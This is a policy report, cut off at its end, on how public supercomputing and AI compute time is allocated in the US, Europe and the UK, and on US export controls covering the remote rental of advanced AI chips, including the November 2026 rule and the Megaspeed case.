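An astronomer who wants to use a large telescope submits a proposal setting out the question, the targets and the hours needed. A panel of other astronomers ranks the proposals, and the observatory works down the list until the time runs out. The European Space Agency helped pay for the Hubble Space Telescope, and in return European astronomers get at least 15% of the observing time. Hubble's director can award up to 10% of the time without going through the panel, often for unpredictable events such as supernovae. In 1995 the director,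 Robert Williams, used his share to point Hubble at an apparently empty patch of sky for ten days, and the resulting picture showed about 3,000 galaxies.

The US Department of Energy (DOE) divides time on its largest supercomputers in a similar way. Up to 60% goes to INCITE, a competition open to researchers anywhere in the world, 30% to a programme for the department's own priorities, and 10% to the directors of the computing centres. Under INCITE's (2024) policies, panels of scientists rate the research while technical staff check that the software can use the machine efficiently. A committee of directors and managers then makes the awards. When requests exceed the time available, the committee may give a project less time than requested, but tries to leave enough for a significant result.

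Researchers submitted 143 proposals to INCITE for 2026 and asked for more than 141 million node-hours, according to OLCF (2026), one of the two host centres. A node is one of the thousands of linked computers in a supercomputer, and here each contains several accelerators. The committee chose 75 projects, more than half of those proposed. In the past only a quarter to a third of new proposals have won, so renewals of earlier awards probably explain part of the difference. INCITE also sets aside 10% of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate, much as oil pipelines reserve a share of their capacity for newcomers.

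The department's own programme, the ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge (ALCC), also handles national emergencies. Applicants must name the DOE research area they serve and a programme manager or sponsor. A project without the sponsor's input will not be competitive, according to the DOE Office of Science's *ALCC FAQ*. ALCC takes back some time mid-year from projects that are slow to use it. It also caps requests, and in 2022 the department would not review any proposal for more than 25% of the available time, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Announces 2022 Leadership Computing Challenge* (2022). The centre directors' awards are smaller and faster. At Argonne National Laboratory they last three to six months and often let a team test its code before it applies for more time (ALCF, 2023).

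Accelerators such as GPUs are much scarcer than ordinary processors. In its 2025 competition, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) awarded 84% of the ordinary computing time that researchers requested but only 31% of the GPU time.

### Hubble's move to anonymous proposals

In 2018 the Space Telescope Science Institute, which manages Hubble's observing programme, stopped telling reviewers who had written each proposal. Applicants had to leave out their names and avoid phrases that would identify them. After ranking the proposals, a panel could read a separate statement of each team's expertise and use it to reject a team that seemed unable to do the work, but not to move a famous team up the list.

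Stefanie Johnson and Jessica Kirk studied the change in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias* (2020), using more than 15,000 applications from 2001 to 2018. Before the change, men's proposals usually succeeded more often than women's. In the first anonymous round, 8.7% of women's proposals and 8.0% of men's won time. The institute approved only about 40 proposals in that round, so a single decision could have reversed the order. The reviewers' scores are better evidence because there are far more of them. Male reviewers had given women's proposals worse scores than men's, and the gap largely disappeared once proposals were anonymous. But Johnson and Kirk compared rounds before and after the change, not proposals assigned at random to the two methods, so something else may have changed as well.

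INCITE asks its reviewers to judge the team's qualifications alongside the science, which may give well-known laboratories an advantage. A compute programme could adopt Hubble's two-stage review, in which reviewers rank anonymised proposals before seeing the teams' qualifications, with little extra work, although reviewers in a small field can often guess who wrote a proposal.

### The US National AI Research Resource

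The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024 to match researchers with machines that universities, federal laboratories and companies already run. NAIRR has no supercomputer of its own. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists about 1,360 H100-class chips at five university computing centres, along with older GPUs and some unusual designs. Other research programmes use some of the same machines.

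Companies provide much of the rest. According to UIDP, an association for university and industry partnerships, NSF had invested $30 million when private in-kind contributions were worth about $80 million a year. These contributions add to what public money can provide but leave NAIRR dependent on its donors. In January 2026, Microsoft, IBM and Voltage Park were still offering cloud computing, while the offers from Amazon, Google and Nvidia's cloud service were "on pause".

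Applicants must work for an eligible organisation in the United States, but they do not need US citizenship to use most machines. Start-ups and small businesses can apply if they have a federal grant, according to ALCF's *NAIRR Program*. Projects must involve AI and finish within 12 months, and applicants must publish the results openly. Proposals must be less than three pages long, and at least two reviewers assess each one. A committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful projects to machines, and may change the amount of computing time. Applicants receive a decision within three months, and successful ones wait another one to three weeks for access. For a short trial on one machine, the review takes two weeks.

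Researchers requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours in the pilot's first year, according to OpenMined's *One Year In*. A GPU-hour is one accelerator running for one hour. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had earlier estimated the supply at about 3.3 million GPU- or node-hours. The figures are only roughly comparable, because partners added machines and a node can contain several GPUs, but demand was clearly many times greater than supply. Even so, about 350 of some 600 requests had led to approved projects by April 2025, according to Antypas's *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (2025). Reviewers probably turned down or reduced many of the largest requests.

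On 1 September 2026 the San Diego Supercomputer Center announced that it would run a permanent NAIRR Operations Center with $35 million from NSF over five years. Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* that the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators by then. The money is for a national portal, training and coordination. Even if the centre spent all of it on renting H100s, it could rent fewer than 300 for the five years at October's transaction price.

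### Europe's AI Factories

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, is a public body funded jointly by the EU and participating countries. It owns its largest supercomputers and shares ownership of smaller ones with the institutions that host them. By July 2026 it was overseeing 19 AI Factories, which combine a supercomputer with expert help for users, and 13 smaller "Antennas" (EuroHPC JU, 2026). According to EU Space (2026), the largest factories are expected to have about 25,000 AI processors each, and total investment in supercomputers and AI Factories is around €10 billion for 2021–2027.

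Small companies and start-ups use the factories for free, while LUMI, the supercomputing centre in Finland, offers other companies pay-per-use access. Universities and public authorities apply through a separate call for science. Beginners who apply through Playground, the quickest route, get an answer in two working days. Playground and the mid-sized Fast Lane take applicants in the order they apply. Larger projects go through an evaluation, with two cut-off dates a month.

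EuroHPC controls 35% to 50% of a supercomputer's capacity, depending on its class, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, and the host country generally uses the rest. Industrial AI projects can use up to 30% of EuroHPC's share, according to Adra (2025), a European AI and robotics association. That is at most 15% of a machine's total capacity. Winners of certain European Innovation Council awards get priority without another evaluation.

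Demand from small companies is strong. FFplus, a related EU scheme that supports generative AI projects, limited one call to 250 proposals and reached the limit in less than 24 hours, according to CESGA, a supercomputing centre in Spain.

### The UK's AI Research Resource

The UK government pays for the AI Research Resource, but universities run the machines. Bristol has Isambard-AI, with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each with an H100-class GPU, and Cambridge has Dawn and the newer Zenith. Projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. The government has promised £1 billion to expand the country's public compute twentyfold over five years.

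Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes three routes to computing time on Isambard-AI that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, offered in 2026. Any UK researcher can apply for a small Gateway award, but only small and medium-sized businesses can use Rapid Access. The largest route, AI Open Access, supported work in fields such as nuclear fusion and medical research. It closed on 17 July 2026, according to the government's *AI Research Resource* (2026).

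The table compares the main routes in Europe and the UK. The European award sizes and decision times come from *Get access*, a guide by IT4Innovations, the Czech national supercomputing centre.

| Route | Award in GPU-hours | Waiting time or deadline | Time to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC Playground | Up to 5,000 | 2 working days | Up to 3 months |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 10,000–50,000 | 4 working days | Up to 3 months |
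| EuroHPC Large Scale | Over 50,000 | 10 days | Up to 12 months |
| EuroHPC science projects | 20,000–90,000 | 1 month | Up to 6 months |
| UK Gateway | Up to 10,000 | Apply at any time | Up to 3 months |
| UK Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 | Apply at any time | Up to 3 months |
| UK AI Open Access | 50,000–1.4 million | Closed July 2026 | 6 or 12 months |

The start-up that needed 120 GPUs for two months would have used about 175,000 GPU-hours. A British company with the same need could run that many GPUs for only a week on a Rapid Access award. A European company could apply for Large Scale access and expect an answer in ten days.

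AI Open Access offered up to 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. That was enough for 160 projects at the minimum award size but only five at the maximum. UKRI has also released large awards in stages. Under an earlier route called Innovator, a team that had not already used a Gateway award had to start with a one-month trial, and UKRI held back the rest of its hours until it had proved that its plan was feasible.

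### Eight projects and 100 units

Suppose a public programme has 100 units of computing time for the year. Eight projects each ask for 50, and none can get a useful result with less than 40. An equal split gives each project 12.5 units, so none gets a useful result. Cutting all requests by the same proportion leads to the same split, because all eight asked for the same amount. Taking turns does not help, because the 100 units are all the machine time available that year. No rule can give more than two projects enough time, because three would need at least 120 units.

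A review panel could rank the eight proposals and give the top two 50 units each. It could also give them 40 each and use the remaining 20 for small trials, which is close to what INCITE does when it reduces awards. A lottery would also select two projects, but the worst proposal would have the same one-in-four chance as the best. A request cap like ALCC's, at 25% of the total, would disqualify all eight.

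An equal split is reasonable when projects can be scaled down to fit their share, as with student exercises or small experiments. First come, first served suits small awards when there is usually enough computing time for everyone, because applicants wait days instead of months. Once demand exceeds supply, it favours people who hear about the call early and have time to apply immediately.

Ranking is the best choice for large awards if reviewers can tell good projects from bad ones, but they may not agree about which are which. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers assess 25 medical research applications and found almost no agreement between reviewers of the same application. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the experiment shows how hard it is to rank good proposals but doesn't test whether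 reviewers can spot bad ones.

This suggests combining review with a lottery. If the panel in the example rejects three weak projects and cannot separate the other five, it can draw two at random, giving each of the five a 40% chance. A lottery is easiest to defend here, because the panel would otherwise be guessing, perhaps in favour of people it knows. It is hard to defend when one project is plainly better or more urgent.

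### Is public compute a commons?

*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) counts NAIRR and EuroHPC among the ways of holding AI resources in common. It draws on the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics for showing that communities can manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems without selling them or handing them to the state. Ostrom found eight features that long-lasting arrangements tended to share. One is collective choice, which means that most people affected by the rules can help change them. Garrido-Merchán considers this the feature that most clearly distinguishes a commons from a company or a regulator.

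Public compute programmes have several of the other features. They define who may apply, check how much time projects use and penalise those that leave it idle. But users seldom make the rules. INCITE's awards committee consists of managers, and its appeals policy covers procedural and clerical errors. NAIRR's matching committee represents the providers. Researchers serve as reviewers, which gives them a say in who wins but not in how much time goes to newcomers or companies. The new Operations Center plans a user forum, which could give users real influence if NSF had to respond to it, but as planned it is closer to consultation.

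These programmes are more accurately described as public services than as a commons. University "condo" clusters are closer to a commons. Research groups buy nodes for a shared machine, have priority on the nodes they paid for and let others use them when they are idle. At some universities, the contributing groups also help set the rules.

The case for letting users run the national programmes is weaker than the case for letting fishers manage a fishery. Fishers have good reason to protect the stock, but computing time cannot be saved for later, and taxpayers pay for the machines. Current users might vote to keep the time for themselves, as INTELSAT's members protected their own system from competitors. Elected users could still hold some seats on the body that sets the rules, alongside representatives of unsuccessful applicants and the public.

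### Are public clusters too small to matter?

Critics can point out that publicly funded systems have far less compute than OpenAI uses. An AI Factory with 25,000 processors, each twice as fast as an H100, would have about 3% of the compute that OpenAI used in December 2025, and Isambard-AI would have about 0.3%. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Isambard-AI would need about three and a half months to match that if it ran at 40% of its peak speed and did nothing else.

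The critics are right that such clusters cannot train models that compete with the leading ones, especially when hundreds of projects share them. But many useful projects need far less. The largest UK award is enough to run 160 GPUs for a year, which would cost about $3.8 million at the October H100 price. A university group could use them to study how open-weight models work or to test ways to make them safer. NSF also supports the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets scientists examine and alter the inner workings of models with a trillion parameters without training one first.

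A government that does want to train large models has to give most of the time to very few projects. Antypas suggests that researchers may need to form consortia to work at the largest scales. The EU has tried a competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which offers up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year, according to the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*. The winner has to give the community broad access to the resulting models, so people who don't use the supercomputer can also benefit.

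The EU also wants to build much larger "AI Gigafactories" with private partners. In one category, three projects would each start with up to twice as many processors as Europe's most powerful AI Factory and later reach at least four times its capacity, according to W.Media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment*. If that AI Factory had 25,000 processors, each project would eventually have the equivalent of at least 100,000. This would still be well below what the largest developers had at the end of 2025, and they are still expanding.

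## Checking who is behind a compute customer

A commercial cloud provider often knows less about its customers than a public computing centre does. Researchers who apply for time on Isambard-AI have to name their employer and describe their project, while a company that rents accelerators may give little more than its name and payment details. This is a problem for US export controls because a company barred from buying an advanced chip can try to rent one, either openly or through a firm whose owners are hard to trace.

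### Renting a chip instead of buying it

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to ship a chip to China, but not to let someone in China use one remotely, so a Chinese company that could not import an H100 could rent one in Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its rules did not cover computing capacity supplied through a cloud because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

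BIS closed a related gap in November 2023 by requiring a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. Country Group D:5 is the BIS list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia and Iran. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the aim was to stop companies from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could no longer buy H100s for its own data centre without a licence. But a Singaporean company could buy them and, as the industry generally understood the rules, rent them to the subsidiary.

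Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were soon among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Import figures do not show how many of those chips served local customers, were rented by Chinese companies, or were smuggled on to China.

### The proposals of 2024 and 2025

The Commerce Department proposed a know-your-customer rule for American cloud providers on 29 January 2024. The rule would also have covered the providers' foreign resellers, and it would have required providers to report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when the Biden administration ended a year later.

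By then the administration had tried a much broader approach. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies faced few limits. Buyers in most other countries could import chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, which the White House equated to roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Data-centre owners who wanted more could apply for approval as trusted operators. The rule also covered some model weights.

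Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted when the rule came out that exporters would not have to comply with most of it until 15 May 2025. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

The announcement left some exporters unsure whether the older ultimate-parent test still applied, because the AI Diffusion Rule had moved that test from one part of the export regulations to another (Crowell & Moring, 2026). A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that sales to a company with a Chinese parent had required a licence since November 2023, wherever the company was located. It also allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using the chips they already had until further notice, but did not settle whether they could rent those chips to Chinese customers.

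### The rule of November 2026

BIS answered that question with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments. It posted the text on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect on publication three days later. BIS described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, interprets this unusual wording as a sign that the government disagreed internally about whether to issue the rule.

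The rule formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule's country tiers, its allowance of 26.9 million TPP and its approval programme for data centres. It replaces them with section 744.24 of the export regulations, which requires a licence from anyone who ships advanced chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, covered companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. A covered company is one with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the ratings of all the chips in question.

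National Law Review converts the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This limit is low compared with what leading developers use. At October's transaction price, 758 H100s would cost about $18 million a year to rent. Running at 40% of their peak speed, they would take about two years to do the computation used to train GPT-4. A customer below the limit can still adapt existing models, run them for many users, or train smaller ones.

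BIS counts capacity at one data centre or across "linked" data centres. Data centres are linked if a physical or digital network lets them work as a unit by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. If BIS counted each data centre separately, an operator could keep each one just under the threshold and connect them with software. But almost every cloud provider moves data and work between its sites, so many operators will have to decide which of these connections make their sites "linked".

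The rule also covers indirect customers, as when a company with no Chinese owners rents accelerators to train a model for a Chinese company, take part in the training, or supply it with a model. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that operators may therefore need information about their customers' customers, and may have to rewrite contracts to get it. Because the rule includes companies that only supply models, a Japanese software firm that sells a translation model to a Chinese retailer might have to tell the data centre where it runs the model about the sale.

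### Knowledge, red flags and chips already installed

A supplier needs a licence under section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable. To discourage suppliers from avoiding such knowledge, BIS expects them to collect enough information about a foreign data centre's customer checks, which must cover direct and indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the restricted countries. If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the supplier must treat this as a red flag. BIS will then presume that the supplier knew about a restricted use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

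The ownership question is broader than the licence test. A Singapore company owned by an individual in Shanghai has no Chinese parent company, and its headquarters may really be in Singapore, so it might not count as a covered company. The data centre's checks should still reveal its owner. BIS says it wants to prevent companies from escaping the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", but law firms disagree on how far this goes. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes companies that Chinese individuals own or control as covered in their own right, while most other summaries mention only headquarters and ultimate parents.

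If a data centre starts to provide restricted access above the threshold after its chips arrive, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence, even though the chips have not moved. This applies to whoever holds the chips, including companies that had no part in importing them and American cloud providers with data centres abroad.

Data centres that already serve covered companies get 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, not just apply for one, if they want to continue. The provision applies to those that supply a "significant volume" of computing power, but the rule does not define the phrase. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) calls it reasonable to read the phrase as more than 12 million TPP. Chips already on their way when BIS published the rule have 30 days to arrive under the old requirements.

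The only exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for shops and social media. The computing capacity must serve no other purpose, the system may not generate text, images, video or software, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. A video app could rent accelerators to decide which clips to show, but not to write captions for them. Operators may not be able to rely on this exemption, because the rule's introduction seems to contradict it. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes a passage there that gives operators serving such systems only 90 days before they need a licence.

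A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of chips being diverted to unauthorised users unacceptably high in those countries, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. The requirement does not apply if the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. For these exempt shipments, the supplier must send BIS monthly reports listing the companies involved and their parents, the destination, and the number and type of chips, according to National Law Review (2026).

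BIS says part of the restriction on renting dates from the 2023 rule, which it interprets as requiring a licence to supply chips to a data centre if a covered company was the main remote user, with more than half the total compute. BIS encourages companies that broke this requirement to report themselves.

### A worked example: 400 accelerators at each of two sites

Suppose a Japanese operator has two data centres, each with 2,000 H100s, that share work and data. It rents 400 H100s at the first to a Singapore company and another 400 at the second to a Thai reseller, which buys computing capacity in bulk and sells it on.

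The operator's contracts show one customer in Singapore and one in Thailand, but the Singapore customer belongs to a Chinese company, and the Thai customer is a reseller that has passed all its machines on to the same Chinese company. Each customer's 400 H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 6.3 million, which is below the threshold. Together, the 800 chips have about 12.7 million, which is above it, so the operator needs a licence unless it reduces the total to 757 chips, just under the threshold.

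To find this out, the operator has to trace the Singapore company's owners to the top of the chain, make the reseller name its customers, and trace those customers' owners too. It then has to add up the machines at both sites for each ultimate parent. Checking names against a government blacklist would not have revealed anything.

Small changes to the facts give different answers:

| Change | Does section 744.24 require a licence? |
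|---|---|
| The two sites are not linked | No, because each provides only 6.3 million TPP |
| The reseller's customer is an unrelated Chinese company | Unclear |
| All the chips are B300s | Yes, because the first 400 alone have 21.6 million TPP |
| The Chinese company only ranks products for its online shop | No, if the supplier reports it and BIS applies the exemption as written |

If the first site had only 700 H100s, the Chinese company would be using 57% of them. BIS would then say that the 2023 rule required a licence, even though 400 chips are well below the new threshold. And if the sites were in Malaysia, the Japanese operator would need a licence to bring in new chips for any customer.

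A reseller may refuse to name its customers. When the operator then orders more accelerators, the supplier will ask about the operator's customers, and an incomplete answer is a red flag that could block the order. Katten advises operators to write contracts that forbid resale to restricted companies and allow audits, suspension and termination. The operator also needs to repeat the check, because a customer's owners can change during a three-year contract.

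### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, became the best-known test of these checks. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* summarises a New York Times investigation into the company. Megaspeed emerged in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, created an offshore unit in Singapore. Megaspeed was little known in the industry but bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia processors. It allegedly let Chinese companies use them or sent them on to China.

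These allegations have different legal consequences. Sending the chips to China without a licence would have been illegal throughout the period. Most people at the time understood the rules to allow renting them to Chinese companies, but BIS now says this was illegal if a Chinese company was a data centre's main user. If Megaspeed still had a Chinese ultimate parent after November 2023, it needed a licence to buy the chips. If individuals outside China had bought the business from 7Road, it might have passed the test.

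Megaspeed says it runs a lawful business and complies with US export controls, and it has hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation. When the newspaper published its report, Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. According to a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, summarised in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), the Commerce Department asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list in June. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation.

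On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six companies linked to it on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign organisations. Suppliers now need a licence to send them any item that US export controls cover, and the department will refuse applications by default. The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* reports that the official reason was a significant risk that the companies would divert advanced chips. This is the agency's judgement about risk, and no court has found that Megaspeed smuggled anything.

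The listing came more than a year after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. By then the company was at the centre of a political scandal over a former executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China, an accusation Beijing calls groundless. Senator Pete Ricketts asked why the listing had taken so long, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned whether Nvidia had known its customer, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

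Bessent's question is fair whatever the investigation finds. When an unknown company that has just separated from a Chinese group wants $2 billion worth of restricted chips, the supplier should check more than its registered address. It should ask where the money comes from, which customers have agreed to rent the machines, and who would lose money if the business failed. The answers can reveal control that does not appear in a list of shareholders.

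### The licence records

Most export licence applications are confidential, but on 19 November 2026, the day the remote-access rule took effect, the House Foreign Affairs Committee released data on applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X chips to Chinese companies. The government began considering such sales case by case under a January 2026 rule, which also requires buyers to keep out unauthorised remote users.

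From December 2025 to May 2026, companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). The table combines the committee's figures with the requests and Pentagon designations from Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. The designations refer to the Pentagon's list of companies that it believes have links to the Chinese military.

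| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | On the Pentagon list at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | Yes |
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 | No |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | No |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | No |
| All buyers | 3.4 million | 879,000 | |

The four companies received about 31% of the approved chips, and critics pointed out that all of them are now on the Pentagon's list. However, the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February, soon withdrew the change, and formally listed them only in June. Only Tencent was on the list when officials approved its licences, but it received 17% of the total, a large share for a company that another department had already linked to the military.

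A Commerce official said in July that shipments of the approved chips had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nvidia later reported $2.4 billion of revenue from H200 sales to China for the three months to October. It has since stopped all H200 shipments to China, including licensed ones.

The other buyers, some of them obscure, account for about 607,000 of the approved chips. Dhar's *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* describes approvals for three that had worried the committee. One was Aivres, which the New York Times had identified as a subsidiary of a sanctioned Chinese company and a supplier of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to Megaspeed. The others were Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix. Reporters who visited their offices in China found them empty, and nobody there had heard of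 either company. An empty office is a good reason to hold up a licence until someone explains it, though it does not prove that the company is a front.

The records also show that Nvidia applied in April 2026 to sell more than 40,000 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service. The data company's past owners include an investment firm controlled by the sister of the former Megaspeed executive, according to Dhar. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list ten months before the application. If the reported ties are accurate, Nvidia either missed the connection between the two companies or found it and judged it harmless.

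Every Nvidia and AMD application stated that the risk of diversion was low, so the statement does not help officials tell a safe buyer from a dangerous one. The form would be more useful if it required facts that officials could check, such as the data centre's address, its power contract and the names of its customers. Nvidia says its shipments were legal and authorised, and the Commerce Department says it followed its national security rules. The records do not contradict either statement, but they suggest that a company can follow the procedure without anyone establishing who the buyer is.

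### Objections to the November rule

Operators outside the United States have to do much of the checking. A Japanese data centre with no Chinese customers still has to document who owns its customers, because its chip supplier will ask. According to Katten, data centres in places such as Europe can still buy American chips for ordinary customers without a licence. Checking will burden small operators more than Amazon or Microsoft, which already have large compliance departments.

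The burden is greater in the five countries with new licence requirements. A Malaysian company needs a licence to import accelerators even if it rents them only to Malaysian hospitals, while an American company in Malaysia does not. BIS replies that diversion is a particular risk in these countries. It will consider how well each country enforces export controls when it reviews applications, which gives governments a reason to improve enforcement. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

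That reply justifies controls on the five countries, but not treating local operators differently from American ones. US authorities can more easily punish a company with an American parent, but having one does not show that the company checks its customers well. A Malaysian operator that passes an independent audit should qualify for the same treatment. The AI Diffusion Rule included an approval programme for data centres that could have served this purpose, but BIS has just repealed the rule.

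Another objection is that Chinese customers will turn to Chinese suppliers. A company that cannot rent Nvidia chips in Singapore may rent Huawei chips at home, and its payments will help Huawei improve them. In the short term, the rule probably still favours the United States. Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI compute by Epoch AI's count, so they cannot quickly replace large amounts of rented capacity. The objection becomes stronger over several years, because a guaranteed market is valuable to a chip designer. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured either effect.

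The government's own licensing weakens its case. It allowed Tencent to buy 150,000 chips, roughly 200 times the number of H200s that a foreign data centre can rent to it without a licence. According to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS says the rule should prevent restricted companies from training advanced models on large amounts of rented compute, and links the rule to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on infrastructure and the military balance. Those dangers do not depend on whether a company owns its chips or rents them. Renting may even be safer, because the operator can end the contract and may be able to see some of what the customer is doing. In that respect the rule's case-by-case review of rentals is sensible. By default, BIS still refuses most direct sales to Chinese companies, apart from sales of the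 less powerful chips that the January rule covers.

Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also complain that the rule does not make clear whether an operator must add together the access of separate restricted companies. Suppose an operator rents 40 H100s to each of 20 unrelated Chinese companies. None could train a large model with 40 chips, but the combined 800 would exceed the threshold. Counting chips separately for each ultimate parent company would fit the rule's purpose better and be easier to apply. BIS could then add a provision for companies that pool their machines. It will accept comments until January 2027, but operators may need licences in February, before it has responded.

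The deepest disagreement is over whether BIS has authority to regulate rentals at all. Congress gave it authority over exports, and BIS used to say that computing services were not exports. The new rule avoids directly contradicting that position by treating a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a transfer of the chips. BIS calls this "a logical extension of existing controls". WilmerHale doubts this, partly because BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS thought it needed the bill. BIS's claim that the 2023 rule already covered some rentals is even harder to defend, since companies had relied on its earlier advice.

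### Bills in Congress

The bill that BIS supported, the Remote Access Security Act, would amend the export control statute to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips through cloud services. This would remove most of the doubt about BIS's authority. *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reports that the House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. It had not become law by 18 November. If it still has not when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

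Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, who released the licence records, has proposed the AI OVERWATCH Act. It would let Congress review and block large sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. His committee approved the bill in January 2026. Congressional review might have drawn attention to buyers such as Maginfra before the licences were granted, but it would also expose each decision to lobbying.

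Sponsors of stalled bills often try to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Lawmakers sometimes drop chip controls from it in the final negotiations. In December 2025, they left out the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China.

The Remote Access Security Act could also address a gap that BIS left. Section 744.24 applies only to data centres abroad, because a chip installed in Virginia has never left the country. A Chinese company's subsidiary could therefore rent 10,000 accelerators in Virginia without triggering the section. The customer-identification rule that the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 would at least have required the cloud provider to find out who owned the subsidiary.

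## Verifying where chips are and what they compute

Customer checks rely mostly on what companies declare. An exporter states how powerful a chip is, a buyer states where the chip will be installed, and a customer states what it will compute. Laboratories can already test the chip's performance, and software can estimate its location with some confidence. Determining what the chip is computing without reading the customer's code is much harder.

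### Testing chips before export

The January 2026 rule on exports of H200-class chips to China allows BIS to consider licences case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, only just qualifies. A chip slightly faster than its exporter declared could therefore belong to a class for which BIS normally refuses licences.

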